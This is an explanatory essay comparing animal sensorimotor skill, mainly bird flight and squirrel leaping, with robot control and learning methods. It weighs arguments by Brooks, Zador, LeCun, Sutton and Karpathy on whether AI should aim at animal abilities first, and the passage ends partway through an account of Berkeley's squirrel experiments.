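# Animal-level sensorimotor intelligence as a goal for AI: what animals can do, what machines can do, and what can be learned from the difference

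## What animal-level sensorimotor intelligence means and how it is compared with machines

Sensorimotor intelligence is the ability to use the senses to guide the body towards a goal in a changing world. Animals show it when they run over loose stones, climb or catch prey. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics want machines to reach the same level.

A small bird flies through a thicket, perhaps one it has never visited, to land on a thin, swaying branch on the far side. Altshuler and Srinivasan (2018), in *Comparison of Visually Guided Flight in Insects and Birds*, liken this kind of flight to a three-dimensional slalom. The bird has to see which openings lead through and whether its wings will fit (budgerigars know their wingspan to within about a centimetre). It then has to land on a branch whose compliance (how far it gives way under a given force) is hard to judge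 before touching it. When the branch dips, the bird has a fraction of a second to steady itself.

A flight like this also draws on physical common sense, a working knowledge of how objects, surfaces and bodies behave that is enough to act sensibly in a new situation. Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, describe it as the capacity to perceive, understand and predict what objects will do, and to use that knowledge to choose an action. Kaelbling, Kanwisher and Jazayeri (2022), in *Embodied Intelligence Mission*, a talk on building robots for the everyday world, give the example of a person looking at a breakfast table. Within a few hundred milliseconds of recognising the objects, the person also sees that the table is supporting the glass, that a hand could lift the glass and that the juice might spill. Nvidia's *Cosmos-Reason1*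 (2025), which aims to give machines the same knowledge, includes mass, material and solidity in it, along with affordances, the actions that an object or surface makes possible for a particular body. For example, a finch can perch on a twig that would not support a goose.

Physical common sense and skilled movement can come apart. Someone can explain exactly why a wet log is slippery and still fall off it.

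Species are good at different things, so "animal-level" does not set a single standard. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) proposes a separate "embodied Turing test" for each species. An artificial animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from that of the living animal.

### Sensing, estimating, acting

*Physical AI* (2026) defines a physical agent as a unit with a goal that perceives physical conditions, acts through its body, and uses feedback from the physical effects to adjust what it does next. A bird flying through a thicket, for example, sees near leaves sweep past faster than far ones. Biologists call this apparent motion optic flow, and the bird's brain can use it to estimate how close the leaves are. The bird then changes course with its wings and tail, which changes what it sees and starts the loop again.

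This estimation can be very simple. Altshuler and Srinivasan explain that honeybees adjust their speed to keep optic flow constant. Nearby surfaces produce more flow, so a bee that follows this rule slows down in clutter without having to calculate distances.

A bee of this kind relies on feedback control, correcting errors after sensing them. Planning ahead, which engineers call feedforward control, means sending commands prepared in advance without waiting for sensory feedback. Feedback control can handle surprises, but it always acts on delayed information. *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions*, a paper on motor control, puts the delay in the nerves at about 10 milliseconds for a shrew and 100 for an elephant, and describes how such a delay can make a reaching hand overshoot its target. When the hand arrives, the signals reaching the brain still place it short of the target, so the brain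 keeps pushing it forward. The correction then overshoots in the other direction.

Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits*, calculated how much this matters for land mammals. In one of their models an animal trips at the start of a stride and has to swing its foreleg forward through 30 degrees. The leg is a pendulum, and the feedback controller sets the turning force at the shoulder (leaving out a constant that offsets gravity) as

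τ(t) = Kp · [θ_target − θ(t − d)] − Kd · ω(t − d)

Here θ is the angle of the leg, ω is its angular velocity and d is the delay. Kp sets how hard the controller pulls towards the target, and Kd sets how hard it brakes. Every measurement in the formula is out of date by d. If Kp and Kd are large, the leg swings back and forth like the overshooting hand, so both have to stay small and much of the muscle's strength goes unused. The planned response avoids this problem because it switches from full force one way to full force the other way at a moment chosen beforehand.

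A one-kilogram animal has a sensorimotor delay of 31 milliseconds. At full sprint, a stride leaves it about 148 milliseconds to respond. A feedback response takes 199 milliseconds and a planned one takes 62, so only the planned response is fast enough. In this task, the same was true for mammals of every size.

The comparison somewhat favors planning because it sets the fastest plan that physics allows against a very simple feedback rule, in a leg with one joint. Real animals mix the two, and they can also use delayed sensory signals to predict where the body is now. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues cite experiments in which people on a robotic balance simulator learned to stand upright with 400 milliseconds of delay added to the human body's own 100 to 160 milliseconds.

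Prediction of this kind needs a forward model, which uses the commands sent to the muscles to predict the resulting sensory input. AI researchers use the broader term world model for any internal model that predicts what will happen next, including the results of one's own actions. In *Hummingbirds use distinct control strategies for forward and hovering flight*, Baliga, Dakin and colleagues (2024) found signs of a forward model in a study of 11 hummingbirds. The birds flew through a tunnel with patterns projected on its walls, and they slowed down when the patterns moved, whatever the direction. Under the honeybee's rule, they would have sped up when the patterns moved along with them, so the result fits better with birds that expect a certain amount of flow and slow down when they don't get it. While hovering, the same birds drifted with the pattern in every direction, as direct feedback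 would make them do. The experiments were exploratory, and the forward model is still a hypothesis that fits the results. In UBC's *Need for speed* (2024), Baliga suggests that the strategies differ because a bird in forward flight receives too much information to rely directly on every visual cue.

In *Coping with compliance during take-off and landing in the diamond dove*, Crandell, Smith and colleagues (2018) found that doves approached perches at much the same speed however much the perches bent, although the researchers had expected the birds to plan for the bending. The doves had practised on perches of wood, aluminium and steel and could tell them apart by sight. The wooden perch bent about 2.6 centimetres under a bird's weight, and the steel one 0.2. The doves steadied themselves after landing, which took 213 milliseconds on wood and 109 on steel. The sample was small (five doves,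 with approach speeds from only three), and the difference in settling time fell just short of statistical significance.

Some adjustments in an animal's movement are mechanical and need no decision. Roderick, Chin and colleagues (2019), in *Birds land reliably on complex surfaces by adapting their foot-surface interactions*, filmed parrotlets whose claws slipped and caught again within one or two milliseconds. The fastest vertebrate locomotor muscle they found on record, in a hummingbird's chest, takes eight milliseconds. They think that elastic tendons release stored energy and snap the claw into place. The neuroscientist Bing Brunton, writing in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), states the general principle that the mechanics of a body greatly simplify what its nervous system has to control.

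### How robots get their policies

A robot's policy is the rule or trained network that turns what the robot senses into its next action. The oldest method is to build the policy by hand from a physical model. An engineer writes down the machine's masses, lengths and forces and works out commands that will produce the intended movement, much as with the pendulum leg above. A hand-built system can also account for missing information. In their talk, Kaelbling and colleagues showed a simulated robot that looks for a grape hidden among objects on a table. It keeps an explicit record of the places it has not yet seen and uses it to plan where to look next. Its makers can inspect the program to see why it moved a particular cup.

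Reinforcement learning replaces the worked-out commands with trial and error. *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) notes that nobody has to specify the correct policy beforehand. The designer supplies a reward signal, such as points for moving forward and a penalty for falling, and training adjusts the policy to earn more reward. A robot that learns to walk this way falls thousands of times, so it usually trains in a simulator. Running the trained policy on a physical robot is called sim-to-real transfer, and it often goes wrong. *UniCon* (2026) attributes this to mismatches between the simulator and the world, both in how things move and in what the robot perceives. One remedy is to randomly vary friction, weights and other properties in the simulator, so that only a policy that works across the whole range does well. Another is to measure the real robot and correct the simulator to match.

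Imitation learning trains a robot's policy to reproduce recorded demonstrations, often from a person who guides the robot. The designer doesn't have to specify a reward, but someone or something must already be able to do the task. Imitation learning and reinforcement learning overlap. *A Recipe for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Manipulation* (2025) describes one method that gives a reward of one for every step in an expert's demonstration and zero for anything else, then uses reinforcement learning to train the policy on these rewards.

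Researchers have long disagreed about how much structure to build into a system by hand. In 2022, Kaelbling bet that structure taken from engineering and from nature lets a robot learn faster, with less data and computing. Kaelbling also granted that a system with less built-in structure might end up better given enough data and computing, but said that nobody could predict how much it would need to overtake the more structured one, or whether it ever would.

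### What "learning from animals" can mean

People who urge AI to learn from animals may mean different things. The least demanding proposal is to use animal abilities as a benchmark. For example, Kaelbling and colleagues planned to give people, monkeys and robots the same task, searching for a grape. An engineer can use such a benchmark without caring how the monkey finds the grape.

Others want to copy a mechanism, which might be a body part such as a claw on an elastic tendon, a sense, or a control rule like the honeybee's. Zador and colleagues give a successful example from the brain, where studies of how a cat's visual cortex processes images inspired the convolutional networks behind much of modern machine vision.

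A more ambitious proposal is to copy how animals become competent, through evolution, development and learning over a lifetime. Zador and colleagues stress that animals are born with most of the skills they need, or pick them up quickly, thanks to innate structure, meaning the wiring and behaviour an animal has before experience shapes it.

Each of these needs different evidence. A drone that flew through a wood faster than a hawk would pass the benchmark, but that would not show whether anything in a hawk is worth copying. To show that a mechanism helps, an engineer has to run the same machine with and without it. Testing a claim about development means training two otherwise identical systems in different ways.

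### Why a gap in performance is hard to read

Marc Badger, who studied how hummingbirds get through narrow openings, used a thought experiment to illustrate the difficulty of comparing animals with machines. He told Sanders, who reported the work for UC Berkeley, that quadrotors, small drones with four rotors, already outperform most birds in open space by most measures. He asked whether a quadrotor with a bird's brain would cross a dense forest in the wind better than an ordinary bird. He left the question open, adding that flapping wings may have many advantages in clutter and turbulence.

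The swap would keep the controller and its learning history but change the body and many of the senses. The result would still be hard to interpret. If the hybrid did badly, the cause might be the rotors, or the brain might be sending commands for wings it no longer had. A budgerigar judges a gap against its own wingspan, and a forward model that predicts the effect of a wingbeat is no use for controlling rotors. Part of the skill lies in the fit between brain and body, which the swap would destroy.

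Comparisons between animals and robots change the body, the senses, the controller and the learning history all at once. A robot whose feet lack the parrotlet's tendons needs its controller to do what the tendons do passively, and it may slip off a perch even if its controller is better than the bird's. Differences in sensing can favor the robot. Some robots rely on external motion capture, in which cameras around the room track the robot and nearby objects, and animals have no such help. The RAI Institute's *Athletic Intelligence* page presents it as an advance that the four-legged robot Spot can now handle objects outdoors using only its own depth camera.

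Signals travel more slowly through an animal's nerves than through a robot's wires, so an industrial robot may manage with fast feedback alone where an animal has to predict. The two could then score the same even though only the animal can predict. A mechanism that evolved to compensate for slow nerves may also be pointless to copy in a robot.

Learning history is the hardest of the four to compare, because it isn't obvious what to count. Vo, Schiffner and Srinivasan (2016), in *Anticipatory Manoeuvres in Bird Flight*, gave their budgerigars at most five practice flights through a gap before recording. But the birds were three to five years old and came from a long line of flying ancestors. Whether a robot's millions of simulated attempts look wasteful depends on whether they are compared with the five flights, the bird's lifetime or its evolutionary history. Kaelbling and colleagues liken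 such training to evolution, which makes the robot's learning look much less slow.

The same animal can seem clever or dull depending on the test. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* adopts the psychologist Firestone's distinction between performance, the score on a task, and competence, the underlying ability. Jazayeri, who studies macaques, has seen the two differ. The monkeys often solve joystick tasks on a screen in contrived ways that don't carry over to new problems, but when the same monkeys are at a table with real objects, they quickly show that they know what they can and cannot do with them.

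Researchers can remove some of these differences. *Comparing driving behavior of humans and autonomous driving* puts human and machine drivers in the same racing simulator, so differences between cars don't affect the comparison. This method doesn't work for a bird and a drone, because they can't control the same body.

Animals' scores also need careful interpretation, because most laboratory flights are easier than a flight through a thicket. *Flying through gaps*, a study of a budgerigar, notes that its bird faced a single opening, whereas a bird in a forest meets the next one almost at once. Crandell and colleagues note that pigeons approach a new perch much more slowly than one they know well. Speeds recorded from practised birds therefore probably overstate how fast the same birds would fly in an unfamiliar place.

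## The arguments for and against aiming at animal abilities first

Walking and seeing are easy for people and hard for machines, while chess is the other way round. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who explained it by evolution. In a passage that Zador and colleagues quote, he called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". He believed that such thought works only because it rests on much older, mostly unconscious knowledge of how to sense and move.

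Many people who want AI to aim at animal abilities first start from this paradox. But it only ranks tasks by difficulty, so they also need an argument for doing the hard tasks first.

### Evolution's timetable

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist then at MIT, argued from the history of life that AI should begin with robots that sense and move. He put the first single cells at about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish at 550 million, the first mammals at 250 million and humans in roughly their present form at 2.5 million. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. Evolution therefore spent most of its time on creatures that could move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. Brooks inferred that these abilities were the hardest part to develop, and that language, expert knowledge and reason must be "all rather simple once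 the essence of being and reacting are available".

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because much of the 3.5 billion years had little to do with seeing and walking. On Brooks's own dates, nearly three billion years passed before the first fish, and for most of that time nothing had eyes or legs. Animals with backbones have existed for about the last sixth of the period. That is still some 200 times as long as humans have existed, so the animal stage remains much longer than the human one.

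How long an ability took to evolve also doesn't settle much about how hard it is, because the same dates can be read both ways. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, discussed this history in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Karpathy guessed that the step from bacteria to animals was hard, because bacteria existed for two billion years without turning into anything like an animal. Animals have been around for perhaps a tenth of the Earth's lifespan, which suggested to Karpathy that the step from animals to intelligence was "not too tricky". But Karpathy was also surprised that intelligence evolved at all, and would have expected animals to go on doing animal-like things.

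How long a trait takes to evolve also depends on whether it helps the animals that have it. Patel relayed a suggestion from the writers Gwern and Carl Shulman that birds also evolved a kind of brain that would become more intelligent if it grew. A bird with a much bigger brain couldn't fly, however, so the brains stayed small. Human intelligence may likewise have evolved late because few animals were in a position to benefit from it. Karpathy proposed counting how many times intelligence evolved independently. Ravens are intelligent, but the brain structures they use are quite unlike those of people, which is slight evidence that intelligence does not evolve so rarely.

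A task that was hard for evolution need not be hard for an engineer, who has other tools. The mathematician Alan Turing saw this possibility in 1948. Brooks recounts in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* that Turing thought building a robot with cameras, microphones and wheels was probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine, but too slow. Turing suggested trying a brain without a body instead, and listed games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics as suitable work for it.

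Turing's list has held up well. The leading systems today are large language models, networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with a founder of reinforcement learning, Patel pointed out that such models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By late 2026 AI systems had also proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and none of these systems had learned to walk first.

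This record fits Moravec's paradox very well but weakens the conclusion that Brooks drew from it, because machines acquired considerable reasoning ability without the sensorimotor abilities that were supposed to make reasoning possible. A defender of Brooks can answer that the machines relied on the abilities of the people they imitate. Richard Sutton told Patel that language models mimic "things that have a model of the world: people". That may be so, but it would only show that somebody has to have dealt with the physical world, not that AI researchers must build a machine that does so before they build one that reasons.

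Sutton had another reason for not reading too much into AI's success in mathematics. Finding a proof mostly means working out what follows from given assumptions, while the consequences of an action in the physical world have to be learned. The methods that work for proofs therefore may or may not work for physical tasks involving objects such as branches and cups.

Brooks had already answered one version of the skip-ahead objection in 1990. The objection was that evolution moved quickly once it had symbols, so perhaps AI could start with symbols and avoid "the early morass". Brooks replied that mobile robots controlled with symbols did worse than robots built up from their own sensors and motors. Two robots of the second kind, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars whose entire control program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. They wandered about, avoided obstacles and followed moving objects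 without hitting them. That is impressive for so little computing, but it is evidence only about getting around a room, and Brooks had no robot that went on to reason.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that robotics was neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. Etzioni argued that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that an agent that works in them is much cheaper to build and experiment on. Many of today's AI agents work in such environments.

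### The embodied Turing test

Zador and colleagues revived the animals-first argument in 2022 with more neuroscience. They hold that the basic ingredients of intelligence are adaptability, flexibility and the ability to generalise from few observations, that animals' circuits for sensing and moving already contain these in some form, and that abstract thought depends on them. They conclude that matching what animals perceive and do would be most of the work of building general AI, and that the step from there to human-level intelligence would be "considerably smaller". They add that rats, mice and monkeys are practical starting points because neuroscientists already have large and growing records of their behaviour and brain activity.

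The claim about the smaller step is the least supported part of this argument. It rests on Moravec's remark that abstract thought is new, so it has the same problems with evolutionary dates. Zador and colleagues also argue that species must share a solid core of abilities, because they evolve new physical skills quickly when their surroundings change. An AI that faithfully reproduced one species might then be easy to adapt to another, "and even to humans". Researchers can test this between animals, for example by turning an artificial rat into an artificial mouse, but that test would not cover language or everything people do with it.

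They also argue from energy use. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, while a human brain uses about 20 watts and could run for more than 5,000 years on the same amount of energy. But this compares the energy used once to train a network with the energy used to run a brain that had already evolved. A fair comparison would have to include some of the energy used by the brain's ancestors during that evolution.

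Their goal is the embodied Turing test, in which an artificial animal has to pass for a live one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. The animals could be robots or simulations. Researchers would start with simple animals such as worms and flies, then move on to fish, rodents and finally primates, using each stage to build the next. In 2023 the group judged that no AI system was close to passing.

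The test's results depend heavily on who does the judging. In Turing's original game, a person questions a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Most people have never watched a beaver build a dam, so a fairly crude machine might fool them, though it would not fool a zoologist. A computer program trained on thousands of hours of tracked limb movements might reject an artificial beaver that live beavers would accept. Zador and colleagues want to use recorded datasets covering much of what a species does, which leans towards this last kind of judge. That may be wise, since they remark that chatbots reveal "how easily we can be tricked" into seeing intelligence, and a furry robot with the right gait would invite the same mistake.

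The choice of opponent also affects how hard a test is. Brooks describes an early version of the Turing test, from 1948, in which a poor chess player tries to guess whether the opponent is another poor player or a program. The human opponent had to be poor because the programs were. Brooks notes that today only a world champion would have any chance of keeping up with a program. Someone who sets an embodied test can likewise make it much easier by choosing a worm instead of a squirrel, a young squirrel instead of an experienced one, or a tree that the squirrel doesn't know.

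To pass for a live squirrel, an artificial one would also have to copy the animal's quirks, such as flicking its tail and freezing at shadows. If live squirrels sometimes misjudge a leap, a machine that never fell could be told apart from them. A neuroscientist who wants a model of a squirrel should require these quirks, because an animal's mistakes are often the best clue to how it works. An engineer who wants a machine that can get through a tree would be wasting effort by reproducing most of them.

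The opposite failure, in which a machine passes the test without having the animal's abilities, is more worrying. A policy trained to reproduce recordings of squirrels could match them in every statistic and still fall when a branch differed from the recorded ones. To catch this, testers have to put both the animal and the machine somewhere new. Zador and colleagues allow for this, since they would let research groups tune the test towards generalisation, memory or social behaviour and use standard challenges to track progress. The test would then be a set of graded challenges instead of a single judgement about whether the machine can be told apart from the animal, which probably makes it more useful.

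### A cat's common sense

Yann LeCun, who helped propose the embodied Turing test, also often compares machines with animals, usually cats. He developed convolutional networks and left Meta in 2025 to start AMI Labs. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he argued that machines can't yet do what a ten-year-old can, "or even what a cat can do", according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. In a lecture that April, he called today's language systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", as quoted in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

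LeCun argues that to act sensibly, a system has to predict the results of its actions. A cat can do this, but in his view language models can't, because they learn about the world from text, which leaves out most of its physical side. He proposes giving machines a world model, so that a robot could simulate several actions and pick the best.

LeCun's method for building a world model, called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), learns a compressed description of a scene and predicts how that description will change. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) gives his explanation of why training a network to predict the next frame of a video fails. A language model predicts the next word by scoring every word in a finite dictionary, but what will come into view when a camera turns is unpredictable, so a video model produces a blurry average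 of the possibilities. JEPA leaves unpredictable details out of its description. For a dropped bottle, it would leave out the path of each droplet, which nobody can predict, though anyone can predict that the bottle will fall and perhaps splash.

LeCun thinks vision provides plenty of data to learn from. All the text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes, and a four-year-old has taken in about as much through the eyes alone. That is roughly 1.6 megabytes a second, assuming twelve waking hours a day. Much of this visual data is repetitive, and there may be less to learn from a byte of video than from a byte of text. Even so, children have a lot of data from which to learn about gravity.

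LeCun says AMI's video models can already detect physically impossible events on screen. Cats have this kind of knowledge too, but catching a mouse takes much more. LeCun told MIT Technology Review that no household robot is as agile as a cat because current models can't predict the consequences of their actions. The lack of such a robot is weak evidence for this, because it would also need something like a cat's muscles, paws and skin. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), the roboticist Martin Hebert points out that picking up a mug involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup. A better world model and a better hand would each help with all of these.

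Brooks, like LeCun, wanted animal-like machines, but he gave nearly the opposite advice on how to build them. He wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date, so a machine should sense it often enough to rely on it directly. Animals provide some support for both views. A sprinting mammal that trips needs a response prepared in advance, as LeCun would expect. The diamond doves dealt with a springy perch after landing on it, which is closer to what Brooks would expect. LeCun's first premise is therefore too strong as a general rule, since prediction matters most when the world changes faster than an animal can sense it.

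### Learning from consequences

Sutton goes further than LeCun. He told Patel that researchers who understood how a squirrel's mind works would be "almost all the way there" with human intelligence too, and he called language "a small veneer on the surface". Because his claim is about understanding, a robot that merely leapt like a squirrel would not be enough.

Sutton's argument for aiming at animal abilities first comes from his view of learning. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Throughout its life, an animal acts, sees what happens and changes what it does next, without being given examples of the correct action. He thinks people learn in basically the same way, so working out how a squirrel learns would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Language models instead learn from examples of what people wrote. Sutton objects that they have no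 goal in the world and cannot learn from ordinary experience that they were wrong.

Sutton and Zador and colleagues agree that AI should learn from animals, but they disagree about whether to copy what animals are born with. Zador and colleagues want to find the circuits that evolution built into animals and use them in AI. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that designers should build in only general methods of discovery, because the world's complexity is endless and hand-made knowledge gets in the way.

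Patel objected that nobody would go to the moon by understanding squirrels. He drew on the work of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone, and no single person could reason them all out. The young have to copy their elders, perhaps improving a few steps, and the knowledge builds up over generations. On this view, imitation lets humans do things that no other animal can, and learning from human text is less unnatural than Sutton makes it sound.

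Sutton accepted Henrich's account but denied that it changed much. He described culture as "a small thing on top of" trial and error and prediction, and pointed out that humans were animals before they had language. He also denied that infants learn by imitation in the relevant sense, because nobody can show a baby which commands to send to its tongue. A baby may want to reproduce a sound, but it has to find those commands by trying.

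This last distinction is sound, and it applies to the seal hunter too, who can watch an elder throw a harpoon but must still learn to throw. But it doesn't justify Sutton's claim of "almost all the way there". Sutton is counting learning mechanisms, to which culture may add little, while Patel is counting what people can do, most of which would vanish without culture. Turing seems to have expected this. By Brooks's account, Turing held in the 1948 paper that people learn largely from the other people around them, and Brooks took up that idea too, despite emphasizing bodies. The disagreement hardly matters for leaping between branches, where Sutton's account is strongest, because little of a squirrel's skill depends on anything like the accumulated culture Henrich describes.

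### Ghosts, planes and birds

Karpathy replied to Sutton within days in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) and conceded a good deal. He agrees that animals may watch demonstrations but are never "teleoperated", with someone else supplying the movements while they learn. Robots trained by imitation learning are often teleoperated.

The disagreement is about where learning starts. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't do so if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement-learning policy does. Karpathy concludes that much of what people call learning in animals is really maturation, and that the rest refines something evolution had already made powerful. Nobody is rerunning evolution, but AI companies have a lot of text, and training on it gives a network a rich starting point that reinforcement learning can then improve. Karpathy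 calls this training "our crappy evolution". He calls the result a "ghost", a statistical distillation of human documents that is a different kind of thing from an animal.

Patel objected to the comparison in the later interview. He argued that the genome is far too small to list every connection in a brain, so animals may inherit a way of learning more than knowledge. Karpathy agreed that some enormous compression must be involved.

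The zebra example seriously weakens the argument that animals prove a machine could learn everything from nothing. It does much less to weaken the idea that animals learn from consequences after birth. Karpathy thinks that animals do use reinforcement learning for movement, and his main doubt is whether people use it for problem-solving. On physical skill, then, he and Sutton disagree about how much is present at birth but agree on a fair amount of what happens afterwards.

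Karpathy ends by suggesting that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds. Planes fly faster and carry more than any bird, without feathers or flapping wings, and AI could likewise become enormously useful without resembling an animal. The analogy is a good argument that AI need not copy animals. But planes succeeded partly by doing a different job from birds. An airliner needs a runway and can't land on a swaying branch, so the analogy offers little reassurance to someone who wants a machine that can. Karpathy doesn't claim otherwise, and forecasts only that ghosts might remain "un-animal-like" and still change the world.

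Karpathy still lists curiosity, play and competition between agents among the ideas worth borrowing from animals, and puts a "double digit percent uncertainty" on the whole view.

### What each position predicts

If Brooks is right, physical skill will remain the bottleneck, and a system that learned to reason first will do badly in a robot because its concepts won't match its sensors and motors. A robot that got most of its competence from text and pictures and needed little physical practice would be evidence against his argument.

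If Zador and colleagues are right, a controller modelled on an animal's circuits should handle unexpected situations better than an otherwise identical controller without them, and an artificial animal of one species should be easy to convert into another. Their claim that the step from animal-level to human-level AI is small is much harder to check, because machines can already do advanced mathematics. If those machines acquire animal skills later, nobody will have built animal-level AI before human-level AI, as the claim describes.

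If LeCun is right, models trained mainly on text should describe physical situations well but handle them badly. Robots that predict the results of their actions should also adapt better to unfamiliar objects than robots that only imitate, and the advantage should be largest in fast movement.

Sutton would expect robots that learn from consequences to overtake robots trained on demonstrations. Go offers a precedent: AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game, beat AlphaGo, which started from human games. Karpathy answers that Go is a small, closed world. Sutton also disagrees with Zador and colleagues about innate structure. Researchers could test this by giving one robot built-in circuits from an animal, leaving them out of an otherwise identical robot, and training both for longer and longer. Sutton's lesson implies that the robot without the circuits will eventually pull ahead, while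 the argument from animal circuits implies that the robot with them will keep an advantage, at least in situations neither has met.

Karpathy's view is harder to disprove because it holds whether or not "ghosts", his term for AI models trained on human data, become more like animals. Its firmest claim is that a robot that starts with broad human data and then improves by trial and error should outperform one that starts with random movements, even if its developers have never studied animals.

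## Squirrels leaping between branches, and a robot built to do the same

Biologists at the University of California, Berkeley, have learned a good deal about how squirrels leap between branches, though nobody yet understands a squirrel as fully as Sutton had in mind. Engineers at Berkeley have built a robot that attempts the same leap.

A squirrel running along a branch towards a gap has to choose where to jump from. Each step shortens the jump but takes the squirrel onto a part of the branch that bends more, which absorbs some of the push. In *Acrobatic squirrels learn to leap and land on tree branches without falling*, Hunt, Jinn and colleagues (2021) tested how free-ranging fox squirrels handle this trade-off, using a magnetic climbing wall they had built with launch pads and artificial branches. According to The Nature Conservancy's *Squirrel Parkour* (2021), they took the wall to the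 woods several times a week for three summers and attracted the squirrels with peanuts.

### Choosing where to jump

Each artificial branch was a cantilever, a beam held at one end only. If a force F pushes down at a distance s from the held end, that point sinks by

δ = F · s³ / (3EI)

E is the stiffness of the material, and I depends on the size and shape of the beam's cross-section. Compliance is δ divided by F, so it grows with the cube of the distance. Suppose a branch one metre long sinks one centimetre under a squirrel standing halfway along it. Under the same squirrel it sinks 3.4 centimetres three-quarters of the way out and eight centimetres at the tip. (Real branches taper, which makes the change steeper still.)

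This matters most at take-off. Suppose a 730-gram squirrel pushes off with a force of three times its weight. The branch bends by three centimetres if the squirrel is halfway along it, and by 24 centimetres if it is at the tip. Bending the branch takes energy equal to half the force times the deflection, or about 0.3 joules halfway along and 2.6 joules at the tip. A squirrel of this weight lands from a one-metre leap with about 2.8 joules of kinetic energy, so the branch would absorb nearly as much energy at the tip as the leap itself requires. A diver on a springboard gets that energy back by waiting for the board to spring up, but Hunt and colleagues did not see their squirrels do this.

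In the first experiment, the squirrels jumped from three branches to a narrow rod. The branches differed in flexibility but had the same thickness, so the animals could not use thickness to judge how far each would bend. On the stiffest branch, some squirrels went so far out that the remaining gap was less than a body length, and they crossed it without being fully in the air. On the more flexible branches, they took off earlier, across gaps of more than three body lengths.

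Hunt and colleagues described the choice with a cost that has two parts:

J(s) = a_g · G(s) + a_c · C(s)

G is the cost of the gap, which falls as the squirrel walks out, and C is the cost of compliance, which rises. The weights a_g and a_c set how much each one counts, and the model predicts a jump from the point where the total is lowest. A simplified version shows how this works. Let G fall by one unit for every unit of distance walked, and let C equal k · s³, where k is larger for a more flexible branch. The total is then lowest at

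s = √(a_g / (3 · a_c · k))

On a branch four times as flexible, the best launch point is half as far from the base. The squirrels also jumped from closer to the base when the branch was more flexible.

The researchers inferred the weights from the squirrels' choices. With compliance and distance weighted equally, the model's predictions were off by 1.16 body lengths on average. The error fell to 0.31 body lengths when the weights were allowed to differ, with compliance weighted 6.2 times as heavily as distance. Letting the weights differ could only improve the fit or leave it unchanged, but a reduction of almost three-quarters across three different branches is large for one extra parameter. The 6.2 ratio is less reliable, because it depends on how the researchers scaled the two terms and because much of the data came from a few animals. *Data from: Acrobatic squirrels* (Full, Hunt and colleagues,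 2021) records 96 leaps by twelve squirrels, three of which made 69 of the leaps.

The squirrels did not all jump from the predicted spot, and their launch point had no detectable effect on how accurately they landed. They may only need a launch point that is good enough. All three branches were equally thick, so the squirrels couldn't tell from thickness how much each would bend. They could have felt each branch give underfoot or remembered it from an earlier visit, but the experiment doesn't show which.

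### Learning from a bad leap

In the second experiment, five squirrels could not choose their launch point. They had to jump from a thin steel beam 2.9 times as compliant as anything they had jumped from before, across a gap at least 1.7 times as long as the earlier average. They also jumped from a rigid beam for comparison.

Hunt and colleagues measured landing error by extending the path of the squirrel's centre of mass and noting how far above or below the perch it would have passed. Errors were small when squirrels leapt from the rigid beam, but some squirrels leaping from the flexible one came in about half a body length too low. Science News' *Squirrels use parkour tricks when leaping from branch to branch* describes how most of them first caught the perch with their front paws and swung around it to pull themselves up. The errors shrank over five leaps, which were 109 seconds apart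 on average, so the learning took about seven minutes.

The squirrels improved by changing their launch speed. The researchers found no significant change in launch angle or in body position at take-off, although with five animals they could easily have missed a small one.

Hunt and colleagues call this error-based learning. The squirrel already has a policy for leaping and recalibrates it when a leap doesn't go as expected. Sutton can cite this as very fast learning from consequences. But recalibrating a leap is much less than learning to leap in the first place, and it fits Karpathy's view that an animal's learning mostly refines abilities it already has.

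The squirrels' mistakes also did little harm. No squirrel fell in the 143 leaps of the first two experiments. A squirrel that misjudges a jump by half a body length can usually hang on, swing round and try again, so it can learn by trial and error high in a tree. A robot that drops to the ground after the same mistake has to withstand the fall before it can try again.

The third experiment varied the distance and height of the landing perch. On the longer jumps, the squirrels rolled in mid-air towards the vertical wall of the apparatus, pushed off it with their feet and carried on to the perch. The researchers had not expected this, and had not intended the wall to be used in the jumps.

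Ten squirrels made 324 leaps in this experiment. They never used the wall when the perch was half a metre away. When it was a metre away, they used the wall every time if the perch was level with the launch platform or lower, and 74% of the time if it was higher. They also used it at a metre and a half, but made few leaps at that distance.

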